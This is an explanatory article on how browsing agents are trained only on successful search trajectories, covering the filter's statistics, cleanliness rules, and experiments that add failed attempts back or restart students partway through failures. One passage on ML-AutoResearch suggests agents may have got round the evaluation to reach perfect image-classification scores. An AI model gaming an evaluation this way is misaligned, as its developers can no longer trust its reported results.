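# Selection effects of training browsing agents only on successful trajectories

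## How browsing agents are trained on successful searches

A browsing agent is a language model that answers questions by searching the web and reading pages. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) calls the simplest form agentic search, in which the system finds the right sources and extracts a short answer with little synthesis. Many developers build a small agent of this kind by having it imitate a larger one. The larger model attempts thousands of research questions, a judge checks its answers, and the small model trains only on the attempts that reached the correct answer.

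Discarding failed searches controls the quality of the training data but also changes its make-up. Questions that the larger model usually answers correctly supply more examples than questions it usually gets wrong. Its most common search methods displace others that might have worked as well, and some ways of ending a search never appear. Statisticians call these distortions selection effects, meaning that the sample differs from the whole because of how it was drawn.

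### An invented search

In an invented example, a browsing agent is asked for the town where a botanist's sister ran a school. The question identifies the botanist only as a former ship's cook who named a moss after her sister. The agent searches for botanists who had been ship's cooks and opens the first result, a biography of a man who cooked on a whaler and later collected ferns. The page mentions no moss or sister, so the agent goes back, adds the moss to its query and finds an obituary of Marit Oldervik, who fits both clues and had a sister called Signe. A search for Signe leads to a local history page that places her school in Brennvik, and the agent answers "Brennvik".

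A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the reasoning, searches, opened pages, tool results and final answer. The trajectory of this attempt contains a recovery, in which the agent notices that a search path has gone wrong and returns to one that can succeed. In another attempt at the same question, the agent might identify both sisters but then name the town where Marit was born, giving a wrong answer after a mostly sound search. That would be a partial trajectory, a term that covers both a piece of an attempt and an attempt that meets only some of the question's requirements. The agent might also read a dozen pages and conclude that the evidence does not support an answer, which is called abstention. A model's solve rate on a question is the share of its attempts at that question that end in the correct answer.

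Researchers often test browsing agents on two benchmarks. BrowseComp requires agents to find obscure facts on the live web. BrowseComp-Plus uses 830 of BrowseComp's questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 pages, so that every agent searches the same material.

### From question set to trained student

The pipeline starts with questions whose answers the developers already know. In *Iris*, a report on two recent search agents, the AllSpark Team (2026) chooses an entity as the answer and follows links between web pages to build a chain of facts leading to it. The team then replaces every other name in the chain with a description, so that a simple text search can't resolve any of the clues. It keeps a question only if a reference model fails to answer it from memory but solves it when given the supporting evidence.

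Next, a strong model, called the teacher, attempts each question with working search tools. Another model, the student, will later train to imitate the teacher's trajectories. The teacher does not see the reference answer. *OneSearch-VL* (2026), which covers images and video as well as text, withholds it until the evaluation.

The judge is usually another language model, which compares the final answer with the reference and allows for differences in wording. Judges make mistakes, and *HybridResearcher* (2026) gives confusing Charles III with Charles Emmanuel III as an example of a case where a single verdict is unreliable. It uses the majority verdict of five during reinforcement learning. A "success" is therefore an answer that the judge accepted, whether or not the pages in the trajectory supported it.

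The success filter then keeps a trajectory only if the judge accepted its final answer. Many developers add further checks. *Iris* drops trajectories with too few tool calls and those that fall into loops, which it detects from how well the text compresses. *OneSearch-VL* uses a second judge to check that each trajectory has at least one useful tool call, is consistent with the tool results and avoids pointless repetition.

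The remaining trajectories are used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to raise the probability of the tokens, or word fragments, in given examples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is the full process of sampling many trajectories, keeping the successful ones and fine-tuning on them. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way for mathematics problems. The trajectories can come from a stronger model or from an earlier version of the model being trained. The mathematics differs between these two cases, as the end of this section's derivation shows.

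A trajectory mixes text that the teacher wrote with text that search engines and web pages supplied, and the student will only ever have to write the teacher's part. A loss mask marks which tokens the model trains to produce and which it only reads as context:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ mᵢ log π_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here π_θ is the student with parameters θ, and xᵢ is the i-th token of the trajectory. The mask mᵢ is 1 for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer, and 0 for the question and the tool results. The student does not search during this training. In *MiroThinker* (2025), for example, the developers recorded the tool results beforehand, so the student never receives the results of a different query.

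*WebDancer* (2025) masks tool results to keep outside text from interfering with learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a different reason: a model trained to predict tool results learns to make up page contents instead of calling the tool, and the loss keeps falling, so it doesn't reveal the problem. *ACC* (2026) argues that masking does not train the student to combine evidence scattered over many turns. That seems too strong, since the final answer is not masked and depends on all of that evidence.

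Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removed the mask from the tool results when they fine-tuned two models on 50,000 command-line sessions. Removing it made little difference after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model trained without the mask solved 7.2% of test tasks on a single attempt, compared with 5.6% for the same-sized model trained with it. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse without the mask on one attempt but better over sixteen. These results may not apply to browsing, because a web page is much harder to predict from a query than a terminal's output is from a command.

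Some developers stop after SFT, while others add a stage in which failures also affect training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of trajectories for the same question, with one marked as better, and raises the better trajectory's probability relative to the worse one's. *TriPhysBench* (2026) applies DPO to an agent that solves physics problems, using pairs that the fine-tuned model itself produced. In outcome-reward reinforcement learning, the student instead makes its own attempts and receives a reward based on the final answer. In *Iris*, the reward is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and an empty answer scores 0 without reaching the judge.

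### From WebGPT to InfoSeek

Browsing agents were trained to imitate searches before developers began keeping only the successful ones. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting passages. Human contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations, each taking around 15 minutes, mostly for questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model learned from these demonstrations to issue the commands the contractors had used.

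Those questions need a paragraph of explanation and have no single reference answer, so the researchers could not filter for exact correctness. Instead, they collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model to predict which one people would prefer. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of the plain imitation model 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues call this rejection sampling, but it is applied when the system answers a question and does not select training data. Their browser also had a command for ending a search without an answer, meant for nonsensical or controversial questions. That purpose is narrower than abstaining for lack of evidence, but the command gave demonstrators a legitimate way to stop without an answer.

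InfoSeek, a dataset and training recipe, is a modern example of training on successful searches. In *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research*, Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 50,000 questions from Wikipedia and other web pages for $571.80. They removed the 2% that a 32-billion-parameter model could answer from memory. They also removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly, could not answer or found ambiguous when given the right pages and some distractors.

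The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, attempted 50,000 of these questions and 5,000 simpler ones from older datasets, twice each. Of the 110,000 attempts, 24,000 (21.8%) passed the filter. Xia and colleagues kept correct trajectories that had taken shortcuts, reasoning that a small model benefits from varied solutions early in training. A student model with 3 billion parameters trained on this set and then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1. The algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to others at the same question, so when some succeed and others fail, training makes the failures less likely instead of ignoring them.

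In the second round, the training examples came from the student itself. Rejection sampling on the new model produced 16,494 trajectories, from which Gemini 2.5 Flash selected 3,450 with multi-turn searches and more careful reasoning. The student was fine-tuned on these, then trained with reinforcement learning for another 100 steps on 14,000 questions it had failed.

The finished model scored 16.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 3.5% for the much larger Qwen3-32B and 55.9% for GPT-5. A version trained by reinforcement learning on the older, simpler datasets scored 3.0%, which suggests that the choice of training questions mattered but does not isolate the effect of keeping only successful searches. Scores have since risen a great deal. The larger *Iris* model, with 397 billion parameters, reached 88.6% on the live-web BrowseComp in September 2026. Its training also began with a teacher's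 filtered successful searches.

### What the filter does to the data

Let p(q) be the frequency of question q in the question set, and π(τ|q) the probability that the teacher produces trajectory τ when it attempts q. Let R(τ) be 1 if the trajectory passes the filter and 0 if it does not. Before filtering, the pair (q, τ) turns up with probability p(q)π(τ|q). The filter multiplies this by R(τ), which deletes the failures, and dividing by the total that remains makes the probabilities sum to one again:

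P(q, τ | kept) = p(q) π(τ|q) R(τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_q Σ_τ p(q) π(τ|q) R(τ)

Z is the share of all attempts that pass, which was 0.218 in InfoSeek's first round. Adding checks for loops or minimum length doesn't change the form of the expression, because each check multiplies R by another 0 or 1.

Consider questions first. The teacher's solve rate on q is s(q) = Σ_τ π(τ|q)R(τ), and summing the kept data over trajectories gives

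P(q | kept) = p(q) s(q) / Z

Training only on successes gives more weight to questions the teacher solves more often than average, less weight to those it solves less often, and none to those it never solves. Developers can reduce this effect by keeping at most one success per question. If the teacher makes K independent attempts at a question q and solves it with probability s(q) each time, the question enters the data with probability 1 − (1 − s(q))^K. This probability rises towards 1 as K grows, unless s(q) is zero, in which case it stays at zero.

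The same reweighting happens among search strategies within a question. Suppose one strategy for the botanist question starts from the moss and another from the ship. Write π(k|q) for the share of the teacher's attempts that use strategy k, and s(q,k) for the share of those attempts that succeed. Then

P(k | q, kept) = π(k|q) s(q,k) / s(q)

A strategy's share of the training data depends on both how often the teacher uses it and how often it works. An excellent strategy that the teacher rarely uses stays rare in the data. If all the strategies work equally well, the filter doesn't change their proportions, and the student learns the teacher's habits.

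*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) points out that selecting successful trajectories selects for both good actions and lucky responses from the environment, and that a model can imitate only the actions. Live search engines may return different results for the same query on different days, so some of the kept trajectories succeeded partly because a particular page happened to come up.

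If the judge can never accept a certain ending, R(τ) is 0 for every trajectory that has it, and extra sampling will not add any of those trajectories to the data. Abstention is one such ending, because every question in these sets has a reference answer and "I could not find it" does not match one, even when it was a reasonable response after the search. InfoSeek and *Iris* also screen out questions that a model cannot answer from the supporting evidence, which removes many of the cases where abstaining would have been right.

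Filtering on the final answer keeps every turn of a successful trajectory, including the poor ones. The trajectory that ends at Brennvik still includes the detour to the whaler's cook, and an ordinary loss mask trains the student on that query just as it does on the useful ones. *Iris* tries to address this by having a judge mark poor turns in correct trajectories and masking up to a tenth of the turns in each.

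### A model's own successes and a teacher's

When the trajectories come from the model in training, SFT on successes is closely related to reinforcement learning. A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model's parameters most increases its expected reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, the expected reward is the model's overall success rate J(θ), and

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇ log π_θ(τ|q)]

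where the average runs over the model's own attempts. A failed attempt has R(τ) = 0 and contributes nothing: the model neither imitates it nor moves away from it. SFT on the successes averages the same term, ∇ log π_θ(τ|q), over the kept data. Putting the model's own π_θ into the selection formula gives

−∇L(θ) = Σ_q Σ_τ [p(q) π_θ(τ|q) R(τ) / Z] ∇ log π_θ(τ|q) = ∇J(θ) / Z

Russo proves as a lemma that the two steps point in the same direction and differ only in length. The loss mask is consistent with this result, because the search engine's responses do not depend on θ and so add nothing to the policy gradient either.

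The equality is exact only when the current model generated the trajectories. After the first update, the trajectories come from an older version of the model, and further steps move the model towards that version's successful behaviour. Russo shows that imitating this behaviour perfectly cannot lower the success rate, although it may barely raise it. The equality also requires the loss to sum the token losses in each trajectory. *WebDancer* divides that sum by the number of tokens, which gives each token in a long trajectory less weight.

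*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that giving failures zero weight leaves an objective that has an upper bound and trains stably, whereas training against failures can ruin a model.

With a teacher's successes the equality breaks down, because the samples come from the teacher's distribution π_T and the gradient still belongs to the student. Rewriting the SFT update as an average over the student's own attempts shows what has changed:

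−∇L(θ) = (1/Z_T) E[(π_T(τ|q) / π_θ(τ|q)) R(τ) ∇ log π_θ(τ|q)]

Z_T is the teacher's overall success rate, and the student must give every kept trajectory a nonzero probability. Successes no longer count equally, because each one's reward is multiplied by the ratio of the teacher's probability for that trajectory to the student's.

Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this factor for models that receive hints while sampling. The algebra is the same when the samples come from a separate teacher. In the paper's example, the verifier scores two correct responses as 1. The model in training gives them probabilities of 1% and 4%, while the source of the samples gives them 10% and 2%, so the effective rewards become 10 and 0.5.

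Training therefore pushes the student most strongly towards successes that are common for the teacher and rare for the student. Kim and Barke find that such reweighting can expose a model to solutions it would hardly ever discover, which can be the whole benefit of having a teacher. It can also tie the model to one familiar family of solutions. The update also no longer follows the student's own success rate, so a query that worked because the teacher had already learned part of the answer may be of little use to a student that has not.

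Researchers disagree about which trajectories to keep. Some think only clean successes belong in the training data, because a student model will copy faulty searches along with good ones. Others think failed attempts contain steps worth learning, which a filter on the final answer discards. A third group thinks that whether the final answer is correct matters little to what the student learns from a trajectory.

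## The case for keeping only correct, clean trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a student to imitate good and bad behaviour alike, so training on an invented quotation, a malformed tool call or the same query sent ten times makes the student more likely to produce it. The Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team (2026) warns in *SearchArt*, a recipe for training search agents, that noisy examples can teach a model to search inefficiently, reason without evidence and answer too early. If that is right, adding failed attempts to the training data makes the student worse.

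A short calculation supports the argument, using the earlier symbols π(k|q) for how often the teacher uses strategy k and s(q,k) for how often that strategy works. A student that perfectly copied all the teacher's attempts would match its solve rate, s(q). A student that copied only the successes would use the strategies in their filtered proportions, π(k|q)s(q,k)/s(q). If it carried out every strategy as well as the teacher, its solve rate would be

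Σ_k π(k|q) s(q,k)² / s(q) = s(q) + Var_k[s(q,k)] / s(q)

where Var_k is the variance of the success rate across the teacher's strategies. A variance cannot be negative, so for this ideal student filtering never hurts. If the teacher splits its attempts evenly between a strategy that works 60% of the time and one that works 20% of the time, copying everything gives a solve rate of 40% and copying the successes gives 50%. The gain vanishes when all the strategies work equally well. Real students are usually smaller than their teachers and carry out some strategies badly, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

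Correctness is also easy to check. A judge only has to compare two short pieces of text, whereas grading the search means reading every turn. On a hard question, a correct answer is also good evidence of a sound search. An agent could name Brennvik without finding the botanist's sister, but it would be unlikely to guess the right small town. *SearchArt* makes a correct answer stronger evidence by favouring questions that a baseline model without search tools fails on every attempt.

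Filters that check only the outcome still let through trajectories that succeeded by luck. *ClawTrack* (2026) raises this objection and keeps a trajectory only if its result is correct and another grader gives its steps an average score of at least 0.65. Most developers of search agents use simpler rules for the same purpose.

### What the 2026 filters remove

Some recipes filter for cleanliness alone. *RE-TRAC* (2026) drops samples that contain invalid tool calls, have fewer than 15 turns or lack a valid final answer, and its listed rules do not include correctness. These rules keep 104,000 of 132,000 samples, or 79%. InfoSeek's correctness filter kept 22% of samples, although the teacher and questions were different.

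*SearchArt* requires a correct answer and then applies several quality checks, including that the teacher take between 3 and 100 turns. The lower limit guards against answers from memory or a lucky first result, but it also removes quick, efficient searches. The upper limit guards against endless searching. *SearchArt* found that many reinforcement learning attempts that outgrew the model's context window consisted of repetitive, unproductive searches, and that faulty tools were not the cause. But the upper limit also discards successes that needed persistence. *SearchArt* seems to allow for this, because during reinforcement learning it penalises redundant tool calls instead of ignoring every overlong attempt.

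The same filter drops trajectories in which more than 20% of tool calls fail. This keeps the student from learning to write broken calls, but calls also fail for reasons outside the agent's control. *SearchArt* lists rate limits, temporary outages and slow responses among the problems of commercial search services, so a trajectory with sensible searches can still be dropped. Two further checks remove answers in a different language from the question and reasoning that repeats itself. The repetition check could also remove a trajectory in which the agent restates its clues at every turn to keep track of them.

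*Iris* goes further by filtering inside correct trajectories. Its loop detector slides a window w along the text and computes

ρ(w) = |w| / |zlib(w)|

which is the length of the text divided by its length after compression with the zlib program. Repetitive text shrinks much more than ordinary prose, so a high ratio in any window marks a loop, wherever it starts and however long each repetition is. A separate check catches consecutive tool calls with identical arguments.

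A judge then labels individual turns in the remaining trajectories. To develop the judge's criteria, the AllSpark Team had it criticise a sample of trajectories freely, then turned the recurring faults into a rubric. The targets include redundant searches, calls to tools that don't exist and reasoning that contradicts the next action.

The judge sees the reference answer, which the teacher did not have. In the botanist example, opening the biography of the whaler's cook was a reasonable step at the time and looks wasteful only in hindsight. The team acknowledges that a turn that seems wasteful by itself is often legitimate exploration. The 10% limit on masking protects such turns, but if a third of the turns in a trajectory are poor, most of the poor turns remain in the loss.

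In later rounds, *Iris* also fine-tunes on successful trajectories from its own reinforcement learning. For each question that the model solves at most half the time, it keeps the shortest success that meets a minimum number of tool calls. This discourages padding and discards every longer route to the same answer.

The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes the strictest rules of the three. For the web-search component of its coding model, the team samples eight attempts per question and drops questions where all or none are correct. It then keeps only trajectories with a correct answer, no failed tool call and no repeated query, so the student never trains on a search that hit an error.

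A rule that rejects any search with a failed call will reject more long searches than short ones. If each call fails independently 2% of the time, a 10-call search has an 82% chance of passing and a 50-call search has a 36% chance. Under *SearchArt*'s 20% allowance, nearly all searches of either length would pass. Hard questions tend to need long searches, so the stricter rule removes more of them even when the teacher makes no mistakes. The ban on repeated queries filters out simple loops, but it also removes searches in which the agent sensibly tries again after a timeout.

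### Experiments that add failures back

The finished agents score well, but those scores can't isolate the effect of filtering, because the developers also chose new questions, teachers and reinforcement learning methods. A fair test of filtering changes only the selection rule.

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind. GPT-4 generated most of the trajectories, which covered six kinds of task, including online shopping, web navigation and database queries. The researchers kept 1,866 trajectories, requiring full marks on every task except web navigation, where they accepted two-thirds because the task was difficult. They then trained one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on filtered trajectories and another on unfiltered ones. Filtering raised the weighted score from 1.34 to 1.96 on the kinds of task in the training data, and from 0.47 to 0.65 on six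 other kinds.

In that experiment, failures included wrong answers, runs where the agent gave the same output three times in a row, and runs where it ran out of space before finishing. The reward rule removed all of them, so the result does not show whether the wrong answers or the broken runs caused the harm.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) reports the test closest to browsing. Gemini 3 Pro attempted 3,000 tasks on copies of six websites, including a forum, a shop and a map. A judge with hints about the expected outcome accepted 2,322 attempts. The student, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 31.0% of the test tasks from the WebArena benchmark before training, 41.5% after training on the accepted attempts, and 37.0% after training on 2,999 unfiltered attempts.

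Adding 677 rejected trajectories lowered the student's score by 4.5 percentage points, to 37.0%, even though it increased the training data by 40%. A student trained on only 715 accepted trajectories scored the same, so the failures cancelled the benefit of about 1,600 additional successes. However, the test used only 381 of the benchmark's tasks, so the difference was about 17 tasks, and chance could account for a good part of it. Lù and Reddy also did not measure how often their judge accepted failed attempts.

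They conclude that the quality of the teacher matters more than the quantity of data. To test this, they trained an older 8-billion-parameter student on successes from three teachers:

| Teacher | Training examples | Student's WebArena score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16,353 | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14,859 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10,943 | 24.9% |

The Flash result is weak evidence for their conclusion, because Flash's student had a third less data. The comparison between the two Pro models is better evidence, because Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied only 9% fewer examples, yet its student scored 9 points lower.

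That result also counts against relying on correctness alone, since all three sets had passed the same judge. The teachers may have solved the tasks differently or succeeded on different tasks. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 78% of the map tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 45%. The content of successful trajectories also mattered in another test, where removing the written reasoning from the 2,322 accepted trajectories lowered the main student's score to 33.6%, a bigger loss than adding the failures had caused.

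In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) compared three rules for selecting training data for agents that improve machine-learning code. GPT-5 attempted each of 555 generated tasks up to 256 times. The first training set had no performance filter. The second excluded attempts whose z-score, the number of standard deviations above that task's average, fell below a threshold. The third kept only attempts that beat the agent's starting code. Cai and colleagues report that this success rule worked best.

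The individual results are more mixed. The success rule scored higher than no filter on nine of the 13 test tasks and lower on four. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 35% to 82%, but the score on the video game Breakout fell from 64.7 to 46.8. Some improvements were tiny, and scores on several tasks vary widely between runs of the same model. The agents reached perfect accuracy on two image-classification tasks, which is higher than carefully built classifiers normally reach, so the agents may have found a way around the evaluation.

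The comparison also used a z-score threshold of 1, although Cai and colleagues found in a separate test that 0.1 worked better. With the threshold at 0.1, the z-score rule beats the success rule on seven tasks, ties on two and loses on four. This result supports removing poor attempts, but not the stricter claim that only successes belong in the data. Unlike the z-score rule, the success rule also removes every task on which GPT-5 never beat the starting code, which was 195 of the 555.

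None of these three studies trained agents to answer research questions by searching the web, although Zeng and colleagues' six other kinds of test task included question answering from Wikipedia. Researchers have also compared training on all trajectories with training on only the successful ones in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The OpenResearcher project found no benefit from filtering for correctness on browsing questions.

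### Correct answers and clean searches

*BrowserForge* (2026) is one of two studies that applied the correctness and cleanliness rules separately. Its cleanliness rule keeps trajectories that end with a valid "finish" action, and its correctness rule keeps those that a judge considers to have completed the task. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 27.0% with the cleanliness rule alone, 29.0% with the correctness rule alone and 31.0% with both. Checking for a valid ending takes almost no compute, and the student trained with only that check scored two points lower than the one trained with only the judge.

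*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from combining the rules. The agents in this study train other language models, and a score of 100 means that the trained models match the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions. The behaviour filter removed trajectories with known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training method without examining any errors. The outcome filter removed trajectories whose final model had not improved.

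The student scored 30.66 with the behaviour filter alone, 26.13 with the outcome filter alone and 53.29 with both. With only the outcome filter, it completed no training runs in two of the 12 test settings, so successful examples had not been enough to teach it reliable working habits. Much of the combined gain came from one benchmark, on calling software functions, where it scored 95 with both filters and 46 or less with either one alone. The student trained with both filters scored zero on competition mathematics. Gao and colleagues attribute their agent's weakness there to the outcome filter, which removed most of the difficult mathematics runs because they rarely produced an improvement.

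Giving the teacher extra guidance about its common mistakes also raised the share of its trajectories that passed from 42% to 56%, which reduced the need for filtering. Unlike a stricter filter, guidance makes the data cleaner without discarding more of the teacher's attempts.

There is less evidence for the more specific rules. Cai and colleagues found that training only on complete trajectories worked better than including long ones cut off at the context limit. That is a reason not to truncate a search, but it does not justify a particular maximum number of turns. None of these experiments tests a loop detector or a ban on repeated queries by itself, and *Iris* reports no run without its turn-level mask.

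The best support for filtering individual turns comes from *ABSeeker* (2026), which weights each step during fine-tuning so that useful steps count for more and poor ones for less. This method beat ordinary fine-tuning on BrowseComp and three other benchmarks, and roughly matched it on a fifth. Its 8,500 training trajectories included failed searches, so the gain did not depend on discarding them.

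## The case for learning from the good steps in failed trajectories

A browsing agent can read ten useful pages, draw one wrong conclusion and give a wrong answer. The success filter then discards the whole trajectory, including the useful steps. Researchers who want to keep those steps argue that a failed trajectory is rarely wrong at every step, and that failures are concentrated on the questions the student model most needs to learn.

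The selection formula supports the point about hard questions. Successes on question q reach the training data in proportion to p(q)s(q), so failures occur in proportion to p(q)(1 − s(q)):

P(q | failed) = p(q)(1 − s(q)) / (1 − Z)

If a teacher attempts two questions equally often and solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the easier question supplies 90% of the successes and the harder one 90% of the failures. On questions the teacher never solves, its failures are the only demonstrations. Those failures could still be useless as demonstrations, so the case for training on them depends on what they contain.

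### How much of a failed search is wrong

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 research tasks. They divided the resulting 2,790 trajectories into spans, each covering one local goal such as finding a source or comparing candidates. Language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them. They counted a span as an error if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the answer, but did not count dead ends or tentative guesses.

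By this measure, 17.4% of the spans in failed trajectories were errors, compared with 6.3% in successful ones. Only 2.9% of retrieval spans were errors, but 60.5% of the spans in which the agent chose between candidates were. Most of the searching in a failed trajectory is therefore sound, though the agent's judgement at the end is often wrong.

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,243 failed searches by eight open-weight models. Only 22.8% failed mainly because the agent never looked in the right place. In a quarter of all the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved. Those trajectories demonstrate successful searching, even though the agent then overlooked the answer.

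These figures overstate how many steps are worth copying, because a step can be free of error and still pursue the wrong person. Liang and colleagues found that 45.4% of tool calls came after the decisive mistake. If the agent in the botanist example settles on the whaler's cook and spends twenty turns looking for his sister, none of those queries helps, even if they are all well written.

### Restarting the student partway through a failure

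Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, identified useful steps without having anyone read them. They started the student from a point the teacher had reached and checked whether it could finish the task.

The main test was WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million Amazon products, in which an agent must find and buy an item that fits a customer's request. The teacher, GPT-4, solved about 35% of the training tasks. The student, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, was trained with RFT, first on GPT-4's successes and then on its own. About half of the tasks GPT-4 had failed remained unsolved, so RFT had no examples to train on for roughly a third of the training tasks.

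On many of these tasks the student bought something unsuitable from the first page of results. GPT-4 had often made the right move, such as opening the next page, and then failed for some other reason. Lan and colleagues recover such moves as follows:

1. They fine-tune the student on the teacher's successes.
2. The student attempts every task from the start.
3. The student also continues each teacher trajectory from M evenly spaced points. For a trajectory of length |τ|, the spacing is l = ⌊|τ| / (M + 1)⌋.
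4. They compare the results from neighbouring points to infer which stretches of the teacher's trajectory helped.
5. They fine-tune the student on selected winning continuations, then repeat the process from step 2.

They set M to 5. The average WebShop trajectory has about eight steps, so l is 1 and the student restarts after each of the first five steps.

Suppose the student loses from the start, wins from point 1, loses from point 2 and wins from point 3. The teacher's steps up to point 1 seem to have helped, the steps from point 1 to point 2 seem to have done harm, and the steps from point 2 to point 3 seem to have undone it. Lan and colleagues look for the earliest point where a loss follows a win:

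i* = min { i : R(τ from i − l) = 1 and R(τ from i) = 0 }

Here i runs over the restart points, and R is 1 if the student's continuation succeeds. In the example, i* is point 2, and the student needs to learn how to recover from there.

The student then trains on at most one solution from the start of each task and one from the point i* in each teacher trajectory. This cap stops tasks with many successful solutions from dominating the data. If several solutions exist, Lan and colleagues choose the one with the fewest teacher steps, since the student already knows how to do the rest. A loss mask covers everything before the point where the solution starts, so the student learns to recover from point 2 without learning the steps that led to it.

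In one of their examples, the task is to find a black living-room wall lamp under $100. GPT-3.5's search returns three products: a crow-shaped lamp, a white deer-head wall light for $162 and another crow-shaped lamp. It rejects the first because it is not a wall lamp and the second because it is not black, then opens the third even though the listing describes a table lamp. On the product page it identifies the mistake and returns to the search, but it eventually fails the task.

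The student could solve this task from the start, but it failed when Lan and colleagues placed it on the table lamp's page. This change from success to failure marks the click on the table lamp as harmful. If the student can succeed from a point after GPT-3.5 returns to the search, the training example consists of that return and the student's successful continuation. The click stays in the context, but the student does not train on it.

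Every step the student trains on therefore comes from a trajectory that succeeded. The method still filters for success, but it lets the student attempt a task from several starting points. A task that the student cannot complete from any of them stays out of the data.

### What the restarts gained

Lan and colleagues compared their method with simpler ways of using the same teacher trajectories. They ran the comparison on a large WebShop set, a random quarter of that set, and ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment where trajectories average about 20 steps. The table shows the share of test tasks each student won.

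| Training method | WebShop, 11,338 trajectories | WebShop, 2,835 trajectories | ScienceWorld, 2,120 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teacher trajectories | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| Teacher successes only | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| RFT, one attempt per task in each round | 52.0% | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| RFT, six attempts per task in each round | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| Restarts from GPT-4's trajectories | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
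| Restarts from GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's trajectories | 62.0% | 50.0% | not tested |

On the large WebShop set, a student that copied whole failures won 37.2%, 9.2 points less than one that copied only successes, which agrees with the earlier evidence for filtering. A student that was also told in the prompt which demonstrations had failed won the same 37.2%. A method that applies DPO to whole trajectories won 42.0%.

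On the smaller WebShop set, which had 1,045 successes, the students trained on all trajectories and on successes alone both scored 39.6%. When successes are scarce, the extra practice from failed trajectories may make up for the mistakes the student learns from them. With four times as many successes, the student may gain less from that practice but still learn the mistakes.

The fairest comparison for the restarts is with six-attempt RFT, because both methods give the student six attempts per task in each round. The restarts scored 4.8 points higher on the large WebShop set, 5.4 on the small one and 6.0 on ScienceWorld. The 62.0% result used eleven attempts per task, so part of its advantage could come from extra exploration. However, extra attempts from the start seem to help little. In a one-round test on the small set, the student stayed below 40% with eleven attempts from the start,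 but reached 40% with one attempt from the start and one restart.

Much of the gain may have come from tasks that the student won by using two of the shop's buttons. With restarts from GPT-4's trajectories, the student won 6.8% of test tasks by using the next-page button and 5.2% by using the back-to-search button, compared with 4.0% and 3.2% for six-attempt RFT. If few tasks needed both buttons, these differences would account for nearly the whole 4.8-point gain.

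The same figures show that keeping only successful trajectories made the student less likely to go back to the search. GPT-4 tried this in 14.0% of tasks, a student trained on all its trajectories in 9.6%, and a student trained only on its successes in 4.0%. Including the failures preserved more of the habit but didn't teach the student to use it well, since the student trained on all trajectories went back and then succeeded in only 1.6% of tasks.

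GPT-3.5's trajectories were about 30 times cheaper than GPT-4's, and restarting from them consistently worked better in the one-round test. Lan and colleagues suggest that a different teacher had more to add because the student had already learned from GPT-4's successes. A weak teacher's failures can therefore be useful if the student takes over at the right moment.

### Why restarts are hard on the live web

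The method assumes that developers can return the environment to any earlier state. A simulated shop allows this, but live websites rarely do, because stock changes, booking sessions expire and earlier clicks may have altered an account. Earlier states are easier to restore for an agent that only searches and reads, since most of its state is the text of its own trajectory. Developers can keep that text up to a chosen step and let the student continue from there, although a live search engine may now return different results. Using a fixed document collection, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, avoids that problem.

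Long searches also make the inference coarser. The failed searches in Liang and colleagues' study averaged 73 messages. If about half of those were tool results, five restart points would lie roughly six turns apart, so one bad query could cause five good ones to be marked as bad. More restart points would fix this, but each requires another long search.

Each restart also produces only one win or loss. If the student had a 50% chance of winning from each of two neighbouring points, it would win from the earlier one and lose from the later one a quarter of the time, and the harmless steps between them would look harmful. The damage is limited because the student still trains only on winning continuations, but some of its recovery examples would start from states that needed no recovery.

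### Finding the harmful step by reading

If the student cannot restart, someone has to find the bad steps in the finished trajectory. Human experts are too slow to do this for a training set. Wang and colleagues' seven annotators each spent more than 300 hours on their 2,790 trajectories.

Their automatic method, DRIFT, follows the agent's claims instead of judging each span separately. A language model lists the claims the agent relied on, noting where each first appeared and which later spans used it. It then checks whether the pages in the trajectory support each claim, traces the unsupported claims to the spans that adopted or repeated them, and marks those spans as errors.

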